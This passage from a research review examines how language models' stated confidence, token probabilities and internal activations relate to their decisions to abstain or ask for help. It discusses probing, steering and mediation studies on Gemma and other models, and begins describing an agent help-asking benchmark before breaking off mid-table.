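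In the earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the response formats favoured token probabilities. The model replied with a single digit in both phases, and in Phase 2 it did not see its previous answer. Stated confidence had a different format but still added 0.035 to 0.064 to the pseudo-R² in the four models, so a shared format cannot explain its contribution. Token probabilities added 0.031 to 0.087, however, so stated confidence had no general advantage. The most cautious reading of the two experiments together is that abstention draws on both kinds of confidence, and that their relative weight depends on the model and on how much the decision resembles a review of a finished answer.

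The two papers share a first author and much of their method, so neither is an independent check on the other. Work by other groups provides only indirect evidence. Ackerman linked delegation to the entropy of token probabilities, while RiskEval and UtilityBench used stated confidence, so none of them shows which of the two measures better tracks the same decision. But on UtilityBench, stated confidence contained useful information that the models' choices did not, so it does more than restate the decision.

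The models in RiskEval rarely acted on their stated confidence. This can be consistent with Kumaran's results, because an AUROC depends only on whether the withheld answers have lower confidence than the others, not on how many answers the model withholds. With the neutral prompt, Gemma 4 abstained on only 4% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and its stated confidence separated those questions from the rest almost perfectly, with an abstention AUROC of 0.97. But the model got about half of the questions wrong and committed to 94% of its wrong answers.

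## What probes find in a model's internal states

Stated confidence and token probabilities are outputs, and either may omit part of what a model has computed about its answer. Researchers look for the missing part by fitting linear probes to the activations at one token and one layer, then testing the probes on questions not used in the fitting. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so the choice of token determines how much of the text they can reflect.

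Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. Kumaran later probed Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 31B just after they answered. Both experiments used the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, and the experimenters recorded the activations before the prompt mentioned abstention. The table gives the best AUROC at any layer.

| Point in the text | Model | Whether the answer is right | Whether the model later abstains |
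|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question, before the options | Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Just before the answer | Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 | 0.77, after controlling for both confidence measures |
| Just after the answer | Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Just after the answer | Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.95 |

### After the question

At the end of the question, Gemma 4's activations carry almost no information about whether its answer will be right. In Gemma 3, activations at this point explained none of the variation in either kind of confidence. The later decision is more predictable, at 0.68, so it depends partly on the kind of question, regardless of the options and the answer. The behavioural experiments could only partly control for this sort of common cause.

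Open-ended questions give a very different result. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations at the end of the question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is the direction from the average activation on questions a model got wrong to the average on questions it got right. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for the models' stated confidence. The question format may explain part of the difference from Gemma 4, since success on a multiple-choice question also depends on how tempting the wrong options are and on lucky guesses.

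The TriviaQA figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they look. A classifier that used only an unrelated model's numerical summary of the question's text beat the probe in five of the six models, so recognising types of question is apparently enough to do well on TriviaQA. The probe's transfer to questions about which country a city is in is better evidence. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the TriviaQA probe to those questions, it scored 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the text classifier. But on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the probe scored close to chance.

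Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pressed them for an answer. The questions that drew this reply lay further towards the "wrong" end of the probe's direction than the questions the models answered incorrectly. So a direction fitted to correctness also picked out deferrals, which is about as close as any of these studies comes to testing transfer between correctness and deferral. But the researchers present this pattern as a qualitative observation, and they had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the direction, so these replies helped to define its "wrong" end. Refitting the direction without them would be a simple and much stronger test.

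A low score on this probe, like other low confidence scores, could mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question has none. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues distinguish their probe from other researchers' earlier probes for unanswerable questions. Every question in their sets has an answer, so their results don't show whether the two kinds of probe find the same signal.

### Just before the answer

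Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma 3's activations at the last token before its answer, after it had processed the question and the options. One probe explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence, and another explained 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence. The predictions were largely independent. The activations explained 27 percentage points of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained, and 45 points of the variation in token-probability confidence beyond what stated confidence explained. Adding either confidence measure to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal representation of confidence.

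The probe for token probabilities had to succeed to some degree, because the network computes those probabilities from the activations at this token. So its success kept rising towards the output, reaching 74% at the final layer. The result for stated confidence is more interesting, because the model produces that rating in a separate call. That probe did best at layers 37 to 40 and did worse in later layers.

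Both results could occur without a single representation of confidence. A linear probe finds the weighted sum of the activations that best predicts its target. If the activations separately encode how familiar a name is, how plausible each option looks and how obscure the topic is, one probe can combine these to predict stated confidence well, and the other can combine them differently to predict token probabilities well.

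The correctness probe revealed no hidden knowledge in the activations about which answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the token probabilities. After accounting for the two confidence measures, what remained of the probe's signal predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51), but the probe was so weak that little signal remained to test.

Token-probability confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.68, stated confidence with 0.64, and the two together with 0.72. After Kumaran and colleagues controlled for both, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the probabilities of all four options, or for difficulty, topic and retrieval, lowered this only to 0.75. So the decision to abstain depends on something that is present before the answer and that neither confidence measure captures well.

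Kumaran and colleagues leave open what the extra signal is. One candidate is the impression that none of the options is right. The abstention prompt included a false warning that this could happen, and probabilities that must add up to one across four options can't show that all four look bad. If so, the signal comes partly from that prompt and should shrink with a neutral one.

### Just after the answer

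In the later experiment, Kumaran gave the model the question, the options and its own answer, and recorded the activations at the next token. In Gemma 4, the decision probe reached 0.94 at layer 38, about 0.12 more than all the confidence measures combined. The gap was wider in Gemma 3, where the decision probe reached 0.95 and the confidence measures 0.65. The correctness probe in Gemma 4 reached 0.66, about the same as the confidence measures did when predicting correctness. Kumaran interprets the decision probe's results as evidence of a readiness to commit that exists before the model is given the option to abstain.

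That timing is not very surprising, because the models decided without random sampling and the abstention instructions were the same on every trial. Only the question, the options and the answer could differ between a trial on which Gemma 4 abstains and one on which it commits. The probe does show that a weighted sum of the activations nearly reproduces the decision.

Comparing the decision probe with a correctness probe is also uneven, because the decision is the model's own behaviour, while correctness depends on facts that the model may never have learned and that no probe could then recover. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports the same imbalance in a setting without abstention. Probes for the option a model would choose often exceeded 90% accuracy and did better than probes for the right option. It would be fairer to compare the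 decision probe with a probe for stated confidence at the same token, because both would then predict something the model does.

Kumaran also scored each trial by its position along the decision probe's direction. Gemma 4's scores formed two clusters, with means 3.06 standard deviations apart. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. Gemma 3's clusters were 2.19 standard deviations apart, and the smaller one held 32.8%, close to the 31.9% on which that model committed. Graded confidence would more naturally form a single cluster, so Kumaran describes the signal as nearly categorical.

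This result is weaker evidence if the probe was fitted to the same trials it scored. Kumaran computes the AUROCs on held-out trials but doesn't specify whether these scores also come from held-out trials. With more dimensions than trials, a linear probe can separate its training trials under almost any labelling, even a random one. The scores would then form two clusters in the same proportions as the labels. There were 2,000 trials, and even models with 3 to 8 billion parameters typically have 2,000 to 4,000 dimensions.

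The published figures allow a rough check. If two groups have bell-shaped scores with equal spread and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gemma 4's separation of 3.06 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98, higher than the 0.94 on held-out trials, which hints that the clusters look cleaner than they should. Gemma 3's separation of 2.19 corresponds to 0.94, in line with its held-out 0.95. The two peaks in Gemma 3 are therefore the better evidence, although they are also less distinct.

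### Perpendicular directions

Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Kumaran found a cosine of −0.01 between the decision and correctness probes in Gemma 4 and about −0.02 in Gemma 3. These directions are nearly perpendicular, but that doesn't establish that the model uses different mechanisms to decide whether to commit and to judge correctness.

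But a cosine near zero is what one should expect by default. Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions have a cosine that typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Errors in fitting the probes pull the measured cosine towards this default. If the errors are independent, it is roughly

$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times a \times b$$

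where $a$ and $b$ are the cosines between each fitted direction and the true one. Suppose the true directions have a cosine of 0.5, and the probes recover them with cosines of 0.2 and 0.4. The measured value would then be 0.04. A correctness probe with an AUROC of 0.66 could easily be that inaccurate.

Two probes can have perpendicular directions and still give highly correlated outputs. Suppose two of the numbers in the activations have a correlation of 0.9. If one probe uses only the first number and the other uses only the second, their directions are perpendicular, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.9.

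The models' behaviour also makes a small cosine likely. Gemma 4 abstained on 16.9% of the questions it had got wrong and 14.1% of those it had got right. When two outcomes are so weakly related, probes for them will tend to be nearly unrelated too, whatever the mechanism. Gemma 4's small cosine therefore adds little to the observation that it was bad at choosing which answers to withhold. Gemma 3 chose somewhat better, abstaining on 75.1% of wrong answers and 62.2% of right ones, so its near-zero cosine is slightly more informative.

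The most important limitation is that Kumaran compares the decision probe only with a correctness probe, and a model's confidence can differ from its correctness. If a model decided whether to defer by comparing a poor estimate of its chances with a threshold, its decision direction would be close to its confidence direction, and both could be far from the correctness direction. Confidence and deferral would still be one capacity, but an inaccurate one. Testing whether they are one capacity or two requires training a probe on stated confidence and applying it unchanged to deferral, then doing the reverse.

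The angle also depends on how researchers find the directions. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to stated confidence and another to accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine between them stayed below 0.04 at every layer, and they conclude that the model probably keeps the two signals separate. However, they took the confidence probe's activations from a prompt that asked only for confidence, and the accuracy probe's from a prompt that asked only for an answer.

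When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average activation on low-scoring questions from the average on high-scoring ones, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. They interpret the reversal as reasoning interfering with confidence. Even if they are wrong, the reversal suggests that none of these angles should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

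Kumaran's own directions for the two kinds of confidence, also found by subtracting averages, had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in Gemma 3. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that stated confidence and token probabilities occupy separate parts of the activations.

### Uncertainty in words

A model can also express doubt through its choice of words. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used another language model to score how doubtful each answer sounded, so that "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scored higher than "Bournemouth". For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they computed the difference between its average activations on questions with doubtful-sounding answers and on questions with confident-sounding ones. The resulting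 direction was similar across three question sets.

This scale treats "I don't know" as high uncertainty, so it ranks hedged answers and abstentions together. This is only limited evidence that they share a representation, because that assumption is partly built into the measure. Ji and colleagues built the direction from the two extremes of the scale. If most answers at the uncertain extreme are abstentions, the direction may mainly encode abstention, and hedged answers might not fall between the two extremes.

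Ji and colleagues compared this expressed doubt with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. They describe the mismatch as a source of confident errors, and some of it surely is, but they acknowledge that refusals can also produce it. A model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt but has a semantic entropy near zero, because all its replies mean the same thing. Llama's refusal rates on the three sets were 5.4%, 9.1% and 42.8%, so the correlation was lowest where it refused most. Mistral 7B shows the same pattern. Some of the apparent gap between internal and expressed uncertainty may therefore be appropriate abstention.

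*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a correctness probe with the stated confidence of a model trained to forecast events. The probe was better calibrated (ECE of 0.044 against 0.093) but ranked the forecasts no better (AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758), so on this test it was no more useful than stated confidence for choosing which forecasts to withhold. The probe was trained on marked answers, so its good calibration is not surprising, and recalibrating the stated confidence on the same answers might have worked as well. However, the probe's calibration advantage persisted on questions from other sources, where a simple recalibration might have failed.

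### Readable but not necessarily used

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its internal states. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe detected the false step with an AUROC above 0.98, but its output barely helped predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence did not reflect the problem either. It took only two values, and the error rates at those values were indistinguishable.

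Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying, though "knowing" may be too strong. The probe's AUROC was already around 0.9 after the first layer, which suggests it relied on a fairly simple cue in the text, although it also detected types of error that were missing from its training data. They had also trained the probe to detect a false step, then used it to rank cases that all contained one. A probe trained on failure itself might have done better.

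Engineers can use a signal that the model does not act on. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes a system in which a correctness probe determines when a model asks a teacher for help. Combining activations from before and after the model wrote its question gave the best predictions of final success. The system in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to select which answers to withhold from models that run their activations through the same layers repeatedly. With 70% of the answers accepted, accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 88.4% for a rule based on surface features of the text. In both systems the deferral policy is outside the model, so their success does not show that the model would use the same signal to defer on its own.

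How much a probe appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also tests a probe applied before the model generates an answer. The probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how often several sampled answers agree, their token probabilities and their length.

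## Experiments that change a model's internal states

Researchers test whether a network uses the information that probes can read by changing its activations and observing how the output changes. These experiments mainly help determine whether confidence reports and deferral depend on the same internal representation. They can also strengthen the case that the two use the same information, because an intervention can rule out common causes that a correlation cannot. They cannot show whether confidence and deferral are one skill, because changing the model's state on a particular question does not improve any of its abilities.

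### How models produce a confidence rating

A model asked how sure it is of an answer could either assess the answer at that moment or look up an assessment it had already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B and TriviaQA questions.

Their prompt shows a question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break, then instructions for choosing one of ten confidence classes. It ends with "Confidence:", and the next token is the model's rating. The activations at the line break cannot reflect the request for a rating, because that comes later. If changing these activations changes the rating, they must already have contained something relevant to confidence.

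The researchers first built a steering direction by averaging Gemma's activations over 25 trials where it rated its confidence "Almost certain" and subtracting the average over 25 trials where it chose "No chance". Gemma's answers were right on all 50, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This order is consistent with a signal that forms at the line break and reaches the final colon in later layers.

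Patching tests whether the activations at one token are enough to restore a rating. The researchers replaced the tokens of the answer with an average over other answers, which reduced high ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token and a single layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered almost all of it, as expected, because the network computes the rating directly from those activations. In a converse test, they left the answer intact and replaced only the line-break activations with an average. This disrupted some ratings, so Gemma appears to use the line break in normal operation too.

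These tests don't show whether the activations at the line break contain information about confidence or only about the content of the answer. To find out, the researchers copied these activations from a donor trial into a recipient trial with a different question, leaving the recipient's question and answer unchanged. Low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Both shifts were larger than those caused by swaps between trials with similar confidence. The line-break activations therefore contain information that affects the rating even when copied to an unrelated question. That information could be an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, but it could also be something that tends to accompany confidence, such as the familiarity of the answer.

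Lastly, the researchers traced the route by blocking attention, which lets the computation at one token use activations from earlier tokens. They used the full prompt and a short one that asks for a rating from 0 to 9 and has only a few tokens between the line break and the final colon.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
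| Short | Final colon to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon to the line break | about 21% |
| Short | Line break to the answer | about 20% |
| Full | All later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens to the last token of the answer | 50% |
| Full | The same, but the line break keeps its connection | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
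| Full | The same, but the line break keeps its connection | 40% |

With the short prompt, cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control, so the model does not seem to assess the answer from scratch at the colon. Cutting the colon off from the line break changed about twice as many. The connection from the line break to the answer mattered at layers 22 to 28, and the connection from the colon to the line break mattered at layers 30 to 36. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model gathers confidence from the answer's tokens, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

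It is less clear how much of the signal takes this route. The best evidence that it is the main one comes from the full prompt. Blocking all later access to the last token of the answer changed half of the ratings, but only 20% changed if the line break kept its connection. However, 40% of the ratings still changed when only the line break had access to the whole answer. The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon, and the model could assess the answer at some of these after the instructions have appeared. The researchers describe retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one.

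Most of these findings held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for other kinds of questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping activations at the line break also worked, but replacing the activations there with an average had no effect. The end of the reasoning text held much the same information, so the model could probably retrieve it from there.

The researchers also describe the assessment as automatic, which is a stronger claim than their experiments support. Their prompt begins by introducing a question and an answer the model gave earlier, which suggests that a review is coming. The model had originally produced its answers under a different prompt. The experiments show that the model assesses an answer before being asked to rate it, but not that it assesses every answer it writes.

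### Steering abstention in Gemma 3

In Phase 3 of their abstention experiment, Kumaran and colleagues steered the decision to abstain. They gave Gemma 3 27B 500 multiple-choice questions with the Phase 2 prompt, in which "5" means abstaining. To choose the trials for their steering direction, they ranked them by the margin

$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_5$$

where $C_1$ to $C_4$ are the rescaled probabilities of the four answers and $C_5$ is that of abstaining. They used only trials on which Gemma had answered correctly. From the 75 with the highest margins and the 75 with the lowest, they selected 25 each, balanced so that no answer position dominated. The direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt.

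Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The table shows the results at the two ends of the steering range, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
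| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 49.9% | 43.1% |

Steering changed the abstention rate by 59.5 percentage points. From the strongest push towards abstaining to the other end of the range, the share of questions Gemma answered correctly rose by 30.1 percentage points and the share it answered wrongly rose by 29.4, so about 51% of the additional answers were right. That is not much worse than the 59.2% for the answers Gemma gave even under the strongest push towards abstaining. Steering changed how often Gemma answered, but Gemma remained poor at choosing which questions to answer. Either a uniform change in confidence or a change in the threshold would produce this pattern.

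### What the mediation analysis measures

Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take. For each steered trial they calculated a confidence shift and a policy shift. The confidence shift is the change in the margin from the unsteered run:

$$M_1 = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The policy shift, $M_2$, is the change in the probability of abstaining at a given confidence in the best answer. To calculate it, they fitted one curve relating confidence to abstention without steering and another with it, and took the difference between the two. They then predicted abstention from the steering strength $X$ and both shifts:

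$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{abstain}) = c'X + b_1M_1 + b_2M_2$$

One unit of steering raised the margin by 0.11, and the coefficient $b_1$ was −5.15. Their product, about −0.55, is the effect through confidence, which is 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The effect through the policy was −0.22, or 26.2% of the total. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence and leaves the decision rule largely unchanged.

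$M_1$ is almost the same as the outcome it is supposed to explain. Gemma always output its most probable token, so it abstained when $C_5$ was larger than the probability of every answer, that is, when the margin was negative. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, a margin of 0.12. The strongest steering towards low confidence, at $X = -2$, lowers the margin by about 0.22, to −0.10. On a question with average probabilities, Gemma therefore switches from answering to abstaining.

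The analysis also can't show that Gemma became less sure of its answers. Suppose steering doubles the probability of abstaining from 0.25 to 0.50 and leaves the four answers in the same proportions. The probability of the best answer then falls from 0.37 to about 0.25 because the five probabilities must add up to one. $M_1$ would record a large loss of confidence, although the best answer's share of the probability given to the four answers stays at 49%. Kumaran and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between the changes in the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining, which they describe as a coherent redistribution of confidence. These changes would tend to show such a correlation anyway because the probabilities have a fixed total.

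The steering direction has a similar flaw, because it may encode a tendency to abstain by outputting "5" as well as confidence in an answer. The best answer had an average probability of 0.64 in the high-margin group and 0.29 in the low-margin group, but the probability of abstaining also differed, at 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group. Kumaran and colleagues built the direction from trials with an abstain option because they wanted the representation that is active when the model chooses whether to abstain. They also note that steering worked best around layer 31, halfway through the network, which suggests a signal well before the output. However, a tendency to abstain could form that early too.

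Controlling for question difficulty left the share through confidence at about 71%, but it does not correct for the overlap between $M_1$ and the outcome. The direct effect that remains after accounting for both shifts is −0.32, or 39% of the total. The three parts therefore add up to 132%, so 67.1% is not a share in the ordinary sense. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the excess over 100% to the nonlinear regression.

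Phase 3 shows that a direction in Gemma 3's middle layers controls abstention, and that this direction distinguishes trials where Gemma strongly favours an answer from trials where it nearly abstains. Showing that the direction represents confidence requires evidence from a setting where Gemma cannot abstain.

### Steering along what the two measures don't share

Kumaran provides some of that evidence with Gemma 4 31B. Kumaran derived steering directions from activations just after the model's answer, in a prompt that did not mention abstaining. One direction was the difference in average activations between the 100 trials with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. Another was computed the same way from token-probability confidence.

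These directions overlapped, so Kumaran removed from each the part that pointed along the other. For stated confidence, this is

$$w_{\text{stated only}} = w_{\text{stated}} - (w_{\text{stated}} \cdot \hat{w}_{\text{token}})\,\hat{w}_{\text{token}}$$

where $\hat{w}_{\text{token}}$ is the token-probability direction scaled to length one. If the cosine between the directions is $k$, this keeps a fraction $1 - k^2$ of the squared length, which was 77% to 88% in Gemma 4. In Gemma 3, whose two directions were much more alike, only 36% would have remained, and Kumaran left that model out because the remainders would have been hard to interpret.

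Kumaran then added each remainder at the last token of a later prompt, where Gemma 4 either committed to its answer or abstained. On 200 questions not used to build the directions, pushing towards low stated confidence increased abstention more than pushing towards high stated confidence reduced it, plausibly because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with. Adding the remainder for token probabilities also shifted abstention. This agrees with the behavioural evidence that each measure helps to predict abstention even when the other is known, and it suggests that deferral does not depend on a single signal that both measures reflect.

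The prompt used to derive these directions had no abstain option, so that option's probability cannot be built into them, unlike in Phase 3. The stated-confidence direction could still include a readiness to commit. Gemma 4 was more likely to abstain on answers with low stated confidence, and a probe at the same token could already predict most of its later decisions. Removing the overlap with token probabilities does not remove that readiness. The experiment therefore fits both of Kumaran's accounts, in which stated confidence is either a noisy estimate of being right or partly a readiness to commit.

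The steering results also call for caution because some of the effect may come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction. The steering strength was 12% of the size of the activations, twice the maximum in Phase 3, and Kumaran chose it as the smallest that reliably changed behaviour. The experiment compared steering only with no steering, and adding random directions of the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone. A general disturbance is less likely to explain the changes in stated confidence, because steering in the two directions had opposite effects.

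The experiment did not test whether the intervention that changed Gemma 4's abstention also changed its stated confidence. So it shows that a direction associated with stated confidence can affect abstention, but not that abstention and stated confidence depend on that direction in the same way.

### Interventions just before the answer

Two results from Gemma 3 27B seem to separate deferral from stated confidence, which would be evidence against a shared representation. In Phase 3, steering at the last token before the answer had a large effect on abstention. But when Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues steered, patched and averaged at the same position, stated confidence did not change.

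However, the two tokens play different roles. In Phase 3, the model outputs its decision immediately after the steered token. In the confidence experiment, it gives its rating only after the written answer and a long set of instructions, so the equivalent token is the final colon, where steering did change the rating. The steering directions and question formats also differed. And steering before the answer could not change which answer the model rated, because the prompt already contained it. The contrast shows that the model makes little use of its state before an answer when it later rates that answer, but it does not show that deferral and stated confidence are separate.

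In Phases 2 and 3, a model that abstains outputs "5" in place of an answer, so there is no answer after which it could store an assessment. This kind of abstention therefore cannot depend on the stored state from which the model retrieves its confidence ratings. Yet ratings from a separate run predicted the Phase 2 abstentions. Either the ratings and abstentions must both depend on something earlier, such as how plausible the options look, or the model must make similar assessments at both points.

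When a model answers first and then decides whether to commit, as in the Gemma 4 experiment, the decision can draw on the stored state. Whether confidence and deferral share a representation may therefore depend on when the model defers. Someone who withholds a draft after reviewing it may be using the same assessment they would report if asked how sure they were. They would have no such assessment if they had declined to write the draft.

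A direct test would start from one answered question, change the activations at the line break after the answer, and then ask the model either for a confidence rating or whether to commit. If both outputs depend on the same stored state, the intervention should move both at similar layers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues measured only the rating after intervening at the line break. Kumaran steered at the end of the decision prompt and measured only the decision.

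### Familiar names and the default refusal

A model can also defer without assessing any answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals that register whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations $x$ at a token as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

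Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $a_j$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Most features are inactive at any given token, which makes it easier to work out what each one responds to.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown, or the reverse, and picked those that scored high on all four types of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film "12 Angry Men" from the invented "20 Angry Men".

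These features affect whether the model refuses to answer. The researchers asked the chat-trained version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Increasing the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on it. Increasing the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. The model originally declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, but it invented a birth date when the researchers increased the known-name feature. It declined to say where LeBron James was born when they increased the unknown-name feature.

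The steering was very strong, about twice the size of the activations, whereas Phase 3 used at most 6%. The researchers therefore compared it with equally strong steering along ten random features. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the features in the version of the model without chat training, so chat training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to refusing.

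A follow-up post on the Effective Altruism Forum points to a related mechanism that Anthropic identified in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress that refusal. This reverses the arrangement in the abstention experiments, where low confidence in an answer leads the model to abstain.

Familiarity with a name is a rough guide to whether the model knows the fact in question. In "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", the signal appears at the end of the name, before the question is complete, so it cannot reflect whether the model knows the birth date. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised a researcher's name and then invented a paper by that person, apparently because the name alone was enough to switch off the refusal. Similarly, in the follow-up post, Gemma 2 2B placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, yet steering its name-recognition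 features still worked.

This could make a model defer badly even when its confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a model recognises an author but considers many different titles plausible for the paper. Its token probabilities would correctly be low, but the familiar name would already have switched off the refusal. The experiments on familiarity did not measure either kind of confidence, so they do not show how often this happens.

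These experiments also don't show that familiarity affects only deferral. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name feature weakens the attention from later parts of the network to the name, which normally lets them retrieve facts about it. Increasing the feature could therefore make the model both less able to answer and more likely to refuse. Unfamiliarity is thus a plausible common cause of low confidence and abstention, and the behavioural experiments could only partly control for it. A common cause would support the view that confidence and deferral use some of the same information, but refusal would not have to depend on confidence in an answer.

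### Neurons that change willingness to answer

Other parts of a network may affect deferral without affecting what the model knows. *Role-Sensitive Neurons* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that assign a model a role, such as that of an expert. On multiple-choice questions with an explicit option to abstain, roles mainly changed how likely a model was to answer rather than abstain, while its underlying knowledge stayed much the same. The study traced this effect to about 0.5% of the neurons, and intervening on them could raise or lower abstention.

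These neurons seem to exist before a model learns to follow instructions, and later training seems mainly to sharpen their effect. In models that lack the relevant knowledge, amplifying them produces what Huang and colleagues call "unwarranted certainty". A developer who amplified them to make a model more decisive would therefore get more answers, whether or not the model had the knowledge to support them.

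What this implies about a common representation depends on whether stated confidence also changes. If amplifying the neurons made a model answer more often without changing its stated confidence, they would probably be adjusting the threshold for answering, and confidence and deferral could still share a representation. If stated confidence also rose, the neurons could be a source of the readiness to commit that Kumaran proposes, because they would raise both stated confidence and the rate of answering without improving the answers.

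## Asking for help in agents and deployed models

The experiments described so far mostly give a model one question at a time. An agent is a language model that works through a longer task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to count the "quick" pit stops in a database of motor races. The agent may know the query language well, so its token probabilities can be high throughout, and the query will run without an error. But nobody has told it how short a stop must be to count as quick. The uncertainty is about what the analyst means by "quick", and the agent may discover it only after searching the database and its documentation for a definition.

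The agent could be rightly sure that its query runs and that it counts every stop under 25 seconds, yet have almost no chance of giving the analyst the right number. Only its estimate of that chance bears on whether to ask. The estimate changes as the work goes on, and the agent has to act on it before doing something it cannot undo.

### Noticing a gap and asking about it

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) uses 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks. Trained annotators planted three to five gaps in nearly every task, 1,131 in total, and had to choose gaps that an agent could neither guess nor look up. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

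The agent can put questions to a tool called ask_human. Behind the tool, another language model compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the missing fact, and otherwise it receives only the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions by precision (the share that target a gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve), and combine the two:

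$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, for an F1 score of 14.5%.

The table shows how often the agents solved a task in at least one of three attempts, both when they were given all the facts and when they had to ask.

| Model and tasks | Solved, full information | Solved, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
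|---|---|---|---|---|---|
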